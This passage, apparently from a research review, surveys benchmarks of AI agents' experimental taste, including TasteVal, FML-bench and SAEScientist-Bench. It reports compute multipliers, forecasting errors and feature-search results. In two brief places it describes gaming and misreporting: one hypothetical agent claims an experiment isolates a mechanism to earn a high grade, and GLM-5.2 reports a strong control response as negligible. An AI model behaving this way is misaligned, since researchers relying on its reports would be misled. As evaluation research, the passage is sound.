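A test can be good even if the researcher expects the guess to pass it. Jhaveri and colleagues note that if the true rule is narrower than the guess, a triple that fits the guess may break the rule and so refute the guess. For the same reason, an agent that thinks a feature responds to all Portuguese text should try more Portuguese, which is how Sol's restaurant request ruled out feature 68458.

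A failed prediction can also be informative. Among the sound experiments in rTaste that missed their thresholds, the reviewers found clear evidence in half, mostly against the hypothesis. Of the sound experiments that passed, 20% left their question open. On one paper, four agents' plans tested whether a model's own errors harm its output more than random errors of the same size. The reviewers read all four results as support for the hypothesis. Three agents had set a threshold of 5 percentage points for the difference and passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 and failed.

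How often an agent's experiments pass depends heavily on how strict a criterion the agent sets. Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually required the cautious end of a confidence interval to clear the threshold, and 25% of their sound experiments passed. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 usually required only the measured value to clear it, and 52% passed. A benchmark that counted successes would score Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 about twice as high, although Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed most of the non-obvious experiments. However, the reviewers recommended a larger follow-up study more often for experiments by Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

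### How far to trust the labels in rTaste

Models made every quality judgement in rTaste, and two of the three auditors, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, were also among the models under test. The auditors judged experiments without seeing who had proposed them, but they may tend to favor the same kinds of experiments as the proposers. In one check, another model planted a defect in a copy of each of ten experiments. The auditors caught eight of the defects and raised no false alarms on the originals.

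They agreed less on some other questions. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was between 0.56 and 0.69 for research value, but only 0.27 for the two models that judged novelty. Of the 415 experiments, Opus 5.5 called 387 distinct from earlier work and GPT-6.1 Sol called 298. The count of 194 would have been different if another pair of models had searched the literature.

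No human researchers proposed, forecast or ranked experiments under the same conditions, so nobody knows whether 38% is a good score. Each model also worked on each paper only once alone and once as a team, so the results don't show how much its choices would vary between attempts. Repeating the runs would be easy, since proposing and running all 415 experiments cost only about $1,600, not counting the audits.

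The agents also knew that all five experiments would run regardless of how they ranked them. They might have ranked them more carefully if only the top two were going to run. Kanke suggests giving agents a fixed budget to divide among their own proposals, letting them revise the split after the first results, and having human researchers do the same for comparison.

### Recognising experiments that can't answer their question

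An agent should check whether an experiment could answer its question before predicting the result. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this in *SoundnessBench*, using 1,099 research plans taken from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They removed the results and used the conference reviewers' soundness scores as labels, dropping papers with middling scores or much disagreement among reviewers. Twelve models then classified each plan as sound or unsound. The table shows how many sound and unsound plans they approved with an ordinary prompt and with one that told them to reject anything not clearly strong.

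| | Unsound plans approved, ordinary prompt | Sound plans approved, ordinary prompt | Unsound plans approved, strict prompt | Sound plans approved, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models | 74.0% | 91.8% | 19.9% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% | 97.2% | 27.8% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 74.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the ordinary prompt, the average model approved nearly every plan. If half of an agent's plans were unsound, this filter would raise the share of sound ones only from 50% to 55%. The strict prompt would raise it to 65%, but would also reject nearly two thirds of the sound plans. The gap between approval rates for sound and unsound plans was 18 points with the ordinary prompt and 16 with the strict one, so the strict wording made the average model reject more plans without making it better at telling sound from unsound. Opus 4.6 was an exception. Its gap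 grew from 25 points to 39. GPT-5.4 had a gap of 39 points with the ordinary prompt, but rejected every plan with the strict one.

The models detect gross errors. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound plans so that the experiment no longer matched the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. Subtler flaws are harder to detect and are common in interpretability, where an agent might conclude from a steering experiment alone that the model normally uses the feature.

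The conference reviewers had read whole papers, so good results may have made a plan look sounder to them. To check this, Ho and colleagues had researchers judge 327 of the plans without the results. The models still approved 64.8% of the plans that these researchers called unsound. However, only one researcher judged each plan, so Ho and colleagues could not measure how often two researchers would agree. The NIH and NeurIPS experiments suggest that agreement might be low. All twelve models are also older than those in rTaste.

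### Forecasting the result of a patching experiment

Models can forecast the results of some interpretability experiments. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used activation patching on simple factual prompts. For example, they patched activations from "Rome is the capital of" into a run on "Paris is the capital of" and recorded whether the answer changed and to what. They then trained models to predict this outcome without doing the patching.

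After training, Qwen3-8B predicted the exact outcome of swaps inside the original Qwen3-8B 64.0% of the time, up from 5.0%. Llama-3.1-8B, a different model of about the same size, reached 54.1% after training on the same data. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that a model has some privileged access to its own workings, but they stress that such predictions need checking against real interventions when the stakes are high.

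This training requires running many swaps to produce the examples. It also covers one narrow type of prompt, so an agent studying the Portuguese replies would have to find out whether the skill carried over. If it did, the agent could use the forecasts to screen thousands of possible swaps, much as it might use attribution patching, and run real interventions only where the forecast was uncertain or where the agent's two hypotheses predicted different answers.

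## Tests under a fixed compute budget

An agent can forecast single experiments well and still use its compute badly, because it also has to use each result to decide what to try next. A more demanding test gives the agent a fixed compute budget, lets it run a series of experiments, and measures how far it gets. *TastyBench* presents research taste as a multiplier on compute, and Jaffe and Sherburn made that idea measurable in TasteVal.

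### Tasks, budget and experts

TasteVal has eight tasks involving text and vision models, such as choosing training data, modelling human preferences and protecting a model against adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep these tasks secret so that no model can train on them, but they published one unused task. In it, the Researcher picks 500 million tokens from about five billion in a pool of raw web text in nine languages. A fixed script trains a small language model on the selection, and the score is the model's average prediction error across the languages, weighted equally. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin but 12 million of Zulu. In a sample exchange, the Researcher starts by giving every language an equal share, which means repeating the Zulu text between four and five times. It might then test whether the repetition helps Zulu more than extra text would help the other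 languages.

The model under test, called the Researcher, only designs experiments and interprets their results. A fixed Coder, Claude Opus 4.8, runs the experiments. Each run has one Nvidia H100 chip and ends after 40 hours of GPU use or 120 hours in total. Thinking and reading don't use up GPU hours. After each submission, the Researcher sees the submission's score on validation data but not its score on test data. The Researcher names one submission as official, and that submission's test score is the result.

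Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts in the relevant fields, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts had the same budget and Coder, and each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field beforehand. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn then tested 20 models, running each one six times on each task.

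### How the compute multiplier works

Two runs seldom end with the same score, so the comparison uses the lower of the two final scores:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU hours at that score / model's GPU hours at that score

The model's multiplier is the expert's hours divided by the model's hours. The run with the lower final score counts as having used its whole budget, and the other run counts only the hours it took to reach that score. If the model needs 20 hours to reach the score that the expert ended with after 40, its multiplier is 40/20, or 2x. If the expert needs 20 hours to reach the score that the model ended with after 40, the model's multiplier is 20/40, or 0.5x.

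Jaffe and Sherburn combine runs with a geometric mean, so a run at 2x and a run at 0.5x average to √(2 × 0.5), or 1x. An ordinary average would give 1.25x, making a model that was twice as fast on one task and half as fast on another look better than the expert.

This definition makes the multiplier very sensitive when two runs end with similar scores. Suppose the model and the expert both stop improving at hour 20. A slightly higher final score than the expert's gives the model a multiplier of about 2x, while a slightly lower one gives it about 0.5x. Such plateaus seem common, since only 21% of GPT-5's runs and 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's improved their test score after hour 30. The errors should partly cancel over many runs, but a single run's multiplier is unreliable.

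The multiplier also doesn't measure how far a model exceeds the expert's best score, and it can't rank models that never reach the score of the expert's first submission. To reduce both problems, Jaffe and Sherburn use GPT-4 and Claude Opus 5.0 as additional reference points. They compare each model with the reference closest in release date, then convert the result into expert units. The conversion adds uncertainty because the ratio between two references varies up to ninefold across tasks.

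### How the models compare with the experts

The table shows results for some of the models. A final score of 1 matches the performance of the expert baseline, and 0 matches that of a deliberately weak solution.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% CI) | Final score | Experiments proposed per run | Experiments cancelled per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 | 23.6 | 1.6 |
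| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 | 23.9 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 | 25.3 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 | 22.4 | 1.3 |
| Human experts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 48.8 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 | 27.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 | 44.0 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 | 84.8 | 0.0 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval is above 1x. The intervals are wide mainly because a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between tasks, and there are only eight tasks. They also treat the experts' results as fixed, although 24 other experts might have set a higher or lower baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend across models than in any one model's multiplier.

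The ranking of the models hardly changed when Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the results as if every run had stopped after 10 hours. Opus 5.5 stayed between 2.0x and 2.4x with any budget from 10 to 40 hours. They also saw no clear sign that the experts would have overtaken the models with more GPU time.

### Why compute savings grow faster than scores

Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months (95% CI 1.7–5.0), compared with every 14.0 months before that. Final scores relative to the experts have doubled every 14.6 months, with no significant change in pace, so they rise by only about 15% in the time the multiplier now takes to double.

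Both trends can hold because the last part of an expert's score takes most of the compute. A weaker model's multiplier is roughly the fraction of that model's compute the expert baseline needed to reach the same final score. For example, o1's multiplier of 0.07 means the expert needed about 7% of o1's compute. The same calculation for other models gives a rough picture of the experts' progress.

| Model | Model's final score | GPU hours the expert baseline needed to match it |
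|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.22 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.78 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.01 | 34 |

Between o1 and GPT-5, the final score rose 2.4-fold but the compute multiplier rose only 1.7-fold. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.8, the score rose 1.9-fold and the multiplier sevenfold. If successive models improved their scores at a steady rate, their progress would therefore seem to accelerate on the compute multiplier as they approached expert level. At least part of the acceleration since December 2025 may come from the flattening of the experts' curve.

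Near expert level, a small improvement in judgement can save many GPU hours, which matters to a laboratory that wants a particular score. But the three-month doubling time does not mean that the models' results are getting twice as good every three months.

The distinction matters for forecasts of AI progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate into the AI Futures Model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the trend will continue and applies to research at much larger scales, and that the parts of taste TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve at the same rate.

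### How the agents spent the budget

The best models got higher final scores than the experts, but they were worse at judging whether a result was more than noise. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts with the strongest runs first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same training with a different random seed. They later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed.

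An agent can waste its budget by trying each change once and keeping the one that scores best. Suppose it tries 20 changes that make no difference, so the scores vary only by chance. The best of the 20 will on average score about 1.9 standard deviations above the true value. An agent that doesn't know how much scores vary by chance will probably think it has found an improvement and build its next experiments on it.

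Fable 5.1 bundled several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually tested one change at a time. As a result, it rarely abandoned an idea partway through, and usually cancelled an experiment only when the code had a bug. *The Between-Round Decision in Autonomous Research* (2026) cites similar findings from longer projects, in which agents were impatient, trusted weak hypotheses too much and made poor use of a limited number of experiments.

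Jaffe and Sherburn found no invented methods among the agents' 540 official submissions, or among about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. They had a model compare the work with the published literature and sort it into four classes. "Tuned" submissions followed an existing recipe, "composed" ones combined published parts, "modified" ones changed the structure of a part, and "invented" ones contained a part that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions counted as invented either; 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. The lack of inventions may therefore reflect the limit of 40 GPU hours, or what these tasks reward, more than a weakness of the models.

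Model runs with higher multipliers contained fewer tuned submissions and more composed and modified ones. Using known methods skilfully was apparently enough to beat the experts. An agent could do the same in interpretability by combining feature search, steering and patching in a sensible order, though TasteVal can't show whether the agent would recognise when none of these methods suits the problem.

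### How strong the expert baseline is

The baseline favours the experts because it is the best of two or more attempts on each task, three on average, while a model's multiplier is an average over all its runs. If one standard deviation among experts corresponds to a factor of two in compute, the best of three will be about 1.8 times as efficient as a typical one. A multiplier of 2.3x against the best expert would then be about 4x against a typical one. Jaffe and Sherburn didn't report a comparison with a typical expert, but they found that the experts' results varied a lot.

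Other features favour the models. The experts could not use AI help, which many researchers now use to plan experiments, so the baseline is weaker than a normal working researcher. The experts also had to learn an unfamiliar way of working. A monitor rejected 5.6 of their experiment descriptions per run, against 0.5 for Opus 5.5, usually because a description left out details that the Coder needed. Rejections per proposal fell by 69% between the first and last ten GPU hours. The rejections used no GPU time, so they probably had little direct effect on the multiplier, though they may have distracted the experts from the research.

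An average run by an expert cost $9,123, including salary at $119 an hour, and an average run by Opus 5.5 cost $282. For the price of one expert run, a laboratory could pay for about 32 runs by Opus 5.5 and keep the one with the best validation score. The compute multiplier includes only GPU hours, so it doesn't reflect this difference. It is a better measure of taste than a cost comparison, but it understates the economic case for using the model.

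The Coder is another possible source of bias because it is a Claude model and may understand descriptions by other Claude models particularly well. Jaffe and Sherburn used a single Coder throughout, so they can't tell whether this affected the results. They also tested whether working through a Coder lowered models' performance. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84x as a Researcher and 0.80x when it did everything itself. The ratio is 1.05 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.67), so the test could have missed a fairly large effect. Working alone, Opus 4.8 did about three times as many training runs but scored its work half as often, and it was slightly more likely to pursue validation score improvements that were due to chance.

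### Predicting scores and thinking longer

Jaffe and Sherburn also used the records of these runs to test forecasting. They asked models to predict the validation scores of 1,173 experiments from 120 runs on four tasks. The models could read the task, the experiment's description, and the descriptions and scores of earlier experiments in the same run.

Tasks use different scoring scales, so Jaffe and Sherburn divided each prediction error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the run, and capped the result at 2. Predicting no change from the previous score gave an average error of 0.608, and predicting the run's best score so far gave 0.561. They also ran 24 of the experiments nine more times each with new seeds. From the variation in scores, they estimated that even a perfect forecaster would have had an average error of about 0.211.

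The best models have closed about half the gap between an error of 0.608 and the estimated limit of 0.211. They may be closer than that to the true limit, because the estimate leaves out variation in how the Coder implements a description. The error has fallen slowly, by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by about October 2030. The compute multiplier has risen much faster over the same period, so better forecasting probably explains only a small part of that rise. Models may have improved more at proposing good experiments or at using the results.

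More thinking between experiments seems to help. The compute multiplier of Opus 5.0 was 0.58x at low reasoning effort, 0.97x at medium and 1.29x at maximum. In another variant, the model had to write 200,000 tokens before it could wait idly for an experiment to finish. On the six tasks in this comparison, the variant was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as ordinary maximum effort but cost 53% more. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so this gain could be due to chance.

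The transcripts suggest how extra thinking could save compute. In the variant, Opus 5.0 often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing a result and listed conditions for stopping an experiment. It cancelled 3.4 experiments per run, compared with 1.3 at ordinary maximum effort. It also searched the literature more widely. Researchers could ask an interpretability agent to do all of this without giving it a score to aim at.

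### Choosing which of fifteen candidates to run

A multiplier for a whole run doesn't show how much of the gain comes from choosing well among the available options. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) isolated that choice at Meta in *AI Research Preference Models*. They started with AIRA-dojo, an agent that repeatedly takes its best program so far, writes a changed version, runs it and records the score. They had the agent write 15 changed versions at each step and added a selector to choose one to run.

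The selector compares candidates two at a time in a knockout tournament. It reads their plans and code, along with earlier programs and their scores. The simpler version chooses by reasoning alone. The other version first spends about five minutes on small pilot runs, for example with fewer training passes, and that time counts against the agent's budget. The same open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, writes the candidates and chooses between them, so any improvement comes from the selection rather than a stronger model.

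Foster and colleagues tested the agent on 20 machine-learning tasks. They ran it ten times on each task and gave each run 24 hours on one GPU. A score of 0 matches the worst result any agent had achieved on the task, and a score of 1 matches the best published result.

| How the agent chooses what to run | Average score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 | 0% |
| By reasoning | 0.711 | 42% |
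| By reasoning after pilot runs | 0.729 | 70% |
| By running all 15 and keeping the best | 0.748 | 100% |

Each share is the method's gain divided by the gain from running every candidate first. The share for reasoning, for instance, is (0.711 − 0.684)/(0.748 − 0.684), or 42%. No laboratory could run every candidate first within the budget; Foster and colleagues counted only the candidate that was kept. That method also isn't a strict upper limit, because the program with the best score now may be a poor one to build on, and a selector that looked further ahead could in principle do better.

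These percentages are imprecise. On a randomly chosen task, a run with either selector had about a 59% chance of beating a run without one. The 95% confidence intervals start at 50.7% for selection by reasoning and 50.2% for selection by pilot runs, barely above the 50% expected if selection made no difference. The two selectors did about equally well by this measure, so it is unclear whether the pilot runs were worth the time they took.

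The agent reached the same score in 14.9 hours with reasoning and 15.5 hours with pilot runs, compared with 24 hours without either. Better selection alone made it about 1.6 times as fast. The agents in rTaste gained little from ranking their own experiments after writing them, but they ranked only five and knew that all five would run.

Foster and colleagues also tested selection on 1,000 pairs of candidates from earlier runs. The correct answer was the candidate that led to the higher test score, either directly or through later versions built on it. This rewards ideas with room to improve, but the labels are biased toward candidates that scored well early, because the earlier agents spent more effort on them, which gave them more chances to lead to a high score.

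GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro picked correctly between 65% and 67% of the time by reasoning alone, and a model that read the reasoning of all three reached 69%. Pilot runs raised GPT-5's accuracy to 79% after five minutes, 83% after half an hour and 84% after four hours. Five minutes of pilot runs therefore improved accuracy more than combining the three models' reasoning, and longer runs added less.

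The way an agent shortens a trial also affects how accurately the pilot predicts. Pilots that used all the data predicted better than pilots on a sample. Accuracy dropped sharply when the agent removed the learning-rate schedule or the data augmentation (altered copies of the training examples) to simplify the pilot, because the candidates often needed them to succeed. An interpretability agent could try one steering strength on five prompts before generating hundreds of replies, but if a feature works only at a higher strength, this pilot would eliminate a good candidate.

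### Different search strategies with the same model

TasteVal compares models, while *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares six research agents' strategies for deciding what to try next. All six agents used GPT-5.4, the same code editor and the same system for running experiments. Each agent had three runs of 100 experiments on each of 18 machine-learning tasks, for 324 runs in total.

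The simplest agent, Autoresearch, makes one change at a time, keeps it if the validation score improves and otherwise undoes it. The much more complicated AI Scientist v2 works through four stages, keeps a tree of alternative solutions and writes a journal of what it has learned. Autoresearch improved scores by an average of 0.192 and the AI Scientist v2 by 0.193, on a scale where 1 usually means going from the worst possible score to the best. Another tree search, AIRA, averaged 0.132.

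Zou and colleagues suggest that the better strategy depends on how often a small change helps. Autoresearch had the highest average on the nine tasks where improvements were plentiful, but ranked sixth of seven agents on the nine where they were scarce. The seven included a new agent, AdaptiveSearch, which starts out like Autoresearch but switches to exploring up to three different approaches in turn if it makes almost no progress over 50 experiments. AdaptiveSearch averaged 0.208 across all 18 tasks.

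This supports the explanation only weakly. Zou and colleagues designed AdaptiveSearch after seeing the other agents' results, then tested it on the same tasks. They also sorted the tasks by how much the agents had improved, so "plentiful" partly means that the agents did well. A test on new tasks would be more convincing, especially since results varied greatly between runs. On one continual-learning task, for example, the AI Scientist v2 averaged 0.349 with a standard deviation of 0.339.

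Zou and colleagues also tested whether any of twelve habits correlated with an agent's final improvement. Neither the number of tokens an agent used nor the number of distinct kinds of solution it tried did. Moving further from the original program had a small positive correlation (0.115), and exploring many directions had a small negative one (−0.140). Neither correlation would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons, and neither is significant within the plentiful or the scarce tasks alone. They are weak evidence that agents should pick one direction and pursue it far.

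Early success is a stronger signal of the final result, but only on some tasks. On tasks where improvements were plentiful, agents that beat the starting program sooner tended to finish higher, with a correlation of −0.437 between the number of experiments before the first improvement and the final result. The correlation was 0.017 on tasks where improvements were scarce. Stopping agents after a slow start would therefore save compute when improvements are plentiful, but would be close to stopping them at random when improvements are scarce. Interpretability probably has many problems where improvements are scarce, such as a search in which dozens of candidate features fail before one works.

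### Searching without a validation score

In all of these tests, the agents normally see a score after an experiment. In the variant of TasteVal closest to interpretability, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule, the validation data and the scores on four tasks. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12x to 0.54x, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14x to 0.057x, but neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had seen their scores as they worked, so the variant probably understates how well the models would do against experts who hadn't.

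The tests the models built for themselves varied in quality. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled its guess at the hidden test's contents. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, and scores on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly. A benchmark with a visible score doesn't measure how well an agent can build its own test.

The variant also shows that a compute multiplier can be based on a score that is calculated afterwards and that the agent never sees. For interpretability, the difficulty is agreeing on which score to use. In the search for a Portuguese feature, GPT-5.6 Sol's submission scored below the reference on average but above it on steering. If an expert with the same budget had produced the reference, Sol's multiplier would have been below 1x using the average and above 1x using steering.

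*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) distinguishes how well a system searches within its budget from how far its score is from true quality. A system can rank high on a leaderboard because it searches well or because its score overstates the quality of its research. Better search leads to better research when the score is well chosen, but with a poor score, a more efficient agent may just find the score's weaknesses sooner.

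GPU hours may also be the wrong budget for interpretability. Reading feature strengths takes very little compute, so a multiplier based on GPU time would mostly reflect the few compute-heavy steps, such as training a dictionary, and would hardly change if an agent chose its contrasting texts well. The same formula works with other limited resources, such as the number of requests or the hours a person spends checking results.

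More fundamentally, these tests reward only the best thing an agent finds, as in Weitzman's search problem. That suits an agent looking for one feature to submit. But an agent trying to explain why a model answered in Portuguese needs to rule out explanations, and its most useful experiment might be an ablation after which the model still answers in Portuguese. Autoresearch would undo that ablation and move on because the score had not improved.

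Researchers could instead rate the choice of experiment directly. In *JANUS* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reads each proposal without its result and grades from 0 to 1 how well it builds on something that already works (exploitation), reduces uncertainty about what to do next (information gain), and tries an untested approach (exploration). Repeating an experiment or isolating a mechanism, for example, can provide information gain. These grades require no validation score, but they measure only a proposal's stated intent. An agent could earn a high grade for information gain by writing that an experiment will isolate a mechanism when it won't. Researchers could check for this by recording the probability the agent assigns to each explanation before and after the experiment, though an overconfident agent could distort that too.

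Researchers can also check an agent's logs for good habits, such as measuring random variation first, as the experts did. An interpretability agent rarely needs a new training seed, but it can test a feature on several passages of the same kind before trusting a difference. Sol did this when it ruled out feature 68458 after testing a second Portuguese passage.

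## Agents searching for features in a model

Sol's second Portuguese passage comes from SAEScientist-Bench, in which Tan and colleagues gave ten agents the same searches and recorded what they did. This makes it an unusually direct test of how agents choose interpretability experiments.

In each task, an agent receives the name of a concept and must submit the SAE feature that best represents it from a dictionary of 131,072 features for Gemma-2-9B-IT. The 20 tasks cover 17 concepts, including six languages, cats, tax filing and weather forecasts. Twelve tasks use a dictionary at layer 9 and eight use one at layer 20. The agent has one tool, which runs on texts the agent writes and either lists the features that respond most strongly or measures candidate features the agent names. The agent can't steer the model or see the evaluation texts or the reference feature. Each agent attempted every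 task three times.

### How the scores work

A feature's response to a text is the average of its three strongest readings on single tokens. Using only the strongest reading would give too much weight to a stray word. Sol's feature peaked at 5.56 on an English sentence containing a few Portuguese words and at 2.96 on a sentence written in Portuguese. The three-token averages were 1.85 and 2.60, so the Portuguese sentence correctly scored higher.

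The rank score compares r, the feature's average position in the dictionary on texts that express the concept, with the reference feature's average position:

rank = 100 × 2r_ref / (r + r_ref)

A feature as prominent as the reference scores 100, and a more prominent one scores up to 200. The selectivity score is

selectivity = 100 × max(0, 2A − 1)

Here A is the share of pairs, each made of one text that expresses the concept and one control text, in which the feature responds more strongly to the first. Ties count as half. Finally,

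steering = 100 × max(0, T − max(T_plain, T_random)) / 4

T is a model judge's average rating, from 0 to 4, of how strongly the concept appears in 20 steered replies. T_plain is the same rating without steering, and T_random is the rating after steering with a random direction of the same size. The overall score is the average of the three.

For example, Claude Opus 5 submitted a feature for Portuguese even though the feature had responded more strongly to English. The evaluation set has eight Portuguese sentences and twelve controls. The feature didn't respond at all to two of the Portuguese sentences, and each counts as position 131,072, so its average position is at least 32,768. The reference's average position is 13, which gives a rank score of 0.08. The feature responded more strongly to the Portuguese sentence in 68 of the 96 pairs, counting ties as half, so A is 0.708 and selectivity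 is 41.7. No steered reply contained any Portuguese, so steering is 0 and the overall score is 13.9.

The rank score drops sharply if a feature doesn't respond to even one sentence. A feature that ranked first in the whole dictionary on seven of the eight sentences but didn't respond to the other would score only 0.16. A low rank score may therefore reflect one or two missed sentences more than general weakness.

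### How close the agents came to the reference

| | Overall | Rank | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference features | 85.56 | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.82 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.41 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.04 | 73.45 | 92.01 | 29.66 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.93 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.57 | 70.25 | 90.90 | 26.55 |
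| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.57 | 69.49 | 86.78 | 22.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.28 | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.34 | 55.63 | 84.19 | 23.19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.27 | 47.66 | 84.85 | 24.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.27 | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 |

The top three agents' scores are too close to separate them, since Kimi K3's overall score had a standard deviation of 1.87 across its three runs and Sonnet 5's had a standard deviation of 2.20. Sol and Luna ran in the coding tool Codex and the other eight models ran in Cursor, so the gap between Sol and Kimi K3 may be partly due to the software.

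The best agents come close to the reference on selectivity. The scale makes them look a little closer than they are, because a score of 92.91 means that about 3.5% of pairs were in the wrong order, compared with 0.5% for the reference. The reference also had an advantage, since Tan and colleagues had checked most of its features on the evaluation texts. The best agent's steering score is only a little over half the reference's.

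Features that agents submit can score higher than the reference, however. For real estate listings, the reference scored 39.4 on steering, while two submitted features scored 90.0 and 94.4. Sol and Grok 4.6 both considered the feature that scored 94.4 but rejected it because it also responded to advertisements for things other than housing. Kimi K3 accepted it because it covered more kinds of listing. Kimi K3's choice did better on the benchmark, but steering with it produced broken text in 52.5% of replies, against 32.5% for the feature Sol and Grok 4.6 preferred. None of the benchmark's three scores measures broken text. Someone who wants to detect listings and someone who wants to edit the model's behaviour could reasonably disagree about which agent had better taste.

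### Good experiments and bad readings

In the Portuguese task, Sol used one text, a restaurant request, to rule out feature 68458. Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6 and Luna submitted that feature in the runs that Tan and colleagues compare, and it scored zero on steering. Based on the published readings, its overall score would be about 15, whereas Sol's choice scored 64.

Opus 4.8 also tested a French passage about Brazil, which kept the topic but changed the language. The reference feature's activation was 45.58, higher than on any of the Portuguese passages in these examples. Opus 4.8 instead submitted a feature whose activation on the French passage was zero. This was a sensible inference from the evidence, but the agent lost points because the feature it submitted was less prominent in the dictionary. That feature scored 68.9 overall, compared with 95 for the reference.

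A control text can also lead an agent to the right choice for a doubtful reason. In the search for a cat feature, Opus 5 found that feature 19127 read 32.92 on a sentence about a cat on a windowsill, slightly more than the reference did. It then tried texts that contain the letters "cat" but no cats:

| Text | Feature 19127 | Reference feature |
|---|---|---|
| A cat sleeping on a windowsill | 32.92 | 30.96 |
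| "Copycat killer" | 44.00 | 1.27 |
| "Catalytic converter" | 24.54 | 0.00 |

Opus 5 concluded that feature 19127 detects the letters, and correctly submitted the reference. But Kimi K3 found a feature with the same number while searching for Portuguese at the same layer. That feature's activation was 35.33 on an English passage about buying vegetables at a market and 39.75 on the Spanish translation, though neither passage contains a cat or those letters in a row. If both searches used the same dictionary, as the layer and numbering suggest, the feature probably responds to much ordinary text, and the "copycat" control was enough to rule it out but didn't show what it represents. A control without "cat" in it would have shown whether the feature detects those letters or responds to text more generally. The benchmark can't detect this kind of mistake because it scores only the feature an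 agent submits.

GLM-5.2 designed inventive controls in its search for a feature of clinical symptoms, but it dismissed the result of one. The first control was a customer complaint with an onset two days after delivery, a severity of 9 out of 10 and a history of similar complaints. One candidate feature responded more to this wording than to real symptoms. Another control described a married accountant's job, family and drinking habits in the style of a medical history, with no symptoms. GLM-5.2's preferred feature had a response of 70.25 on this text, which GLM-5.2 called negligible in its report before submitting the feature. When Tan and colleagues steered the model with this feature and asked it to introduce itself, the model presented itself as a 32-year-old man with hypertension and diabetes.

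Opus 5 had made the same mistake in its Portuguese search, when it ignored the result of its own control. Both agents would have scored well on a test of experimental taste that graded only the texts they proposed.

### How the agents spent their searches

The agents divided their effort very differently. The table gives averages per investigation. The last column is the overall score divided by the number of requests, which is the simplest way to calculate a score per query.

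| | Requests | Different texts | Candidates tested | Points per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 4.9 | 38.9 | 32.0 | 13.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.9 | 77.6 | 80.2 | 7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.8 | 51.2 | 13.6 | 9.6 |
| Grok 4.6 | 8.6 | 62.2 | 51.6 | 7.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.0 | 37.5 | 16.1 | 12.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20.7 | 83.4 | 67.3 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.0 | 115.1 | 20.2 | 7.2 |
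| GPT-5.5 | 4.9 | 51.4 | 22.8 | 11.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.3 | 32.5 | 40.0 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.1 | 87.9 | 21.9 | 6.2 |

Opus 5 screened many candidates on a moderate number of texts, while Sol tested a quarter as many candidates on 50% more texts. Kimi K3 made few requests and seldom asked for new candidates once it had started testing. Across the ten agents, those that made more requests did not tend to score higher overall (the rank correlation was about zero).

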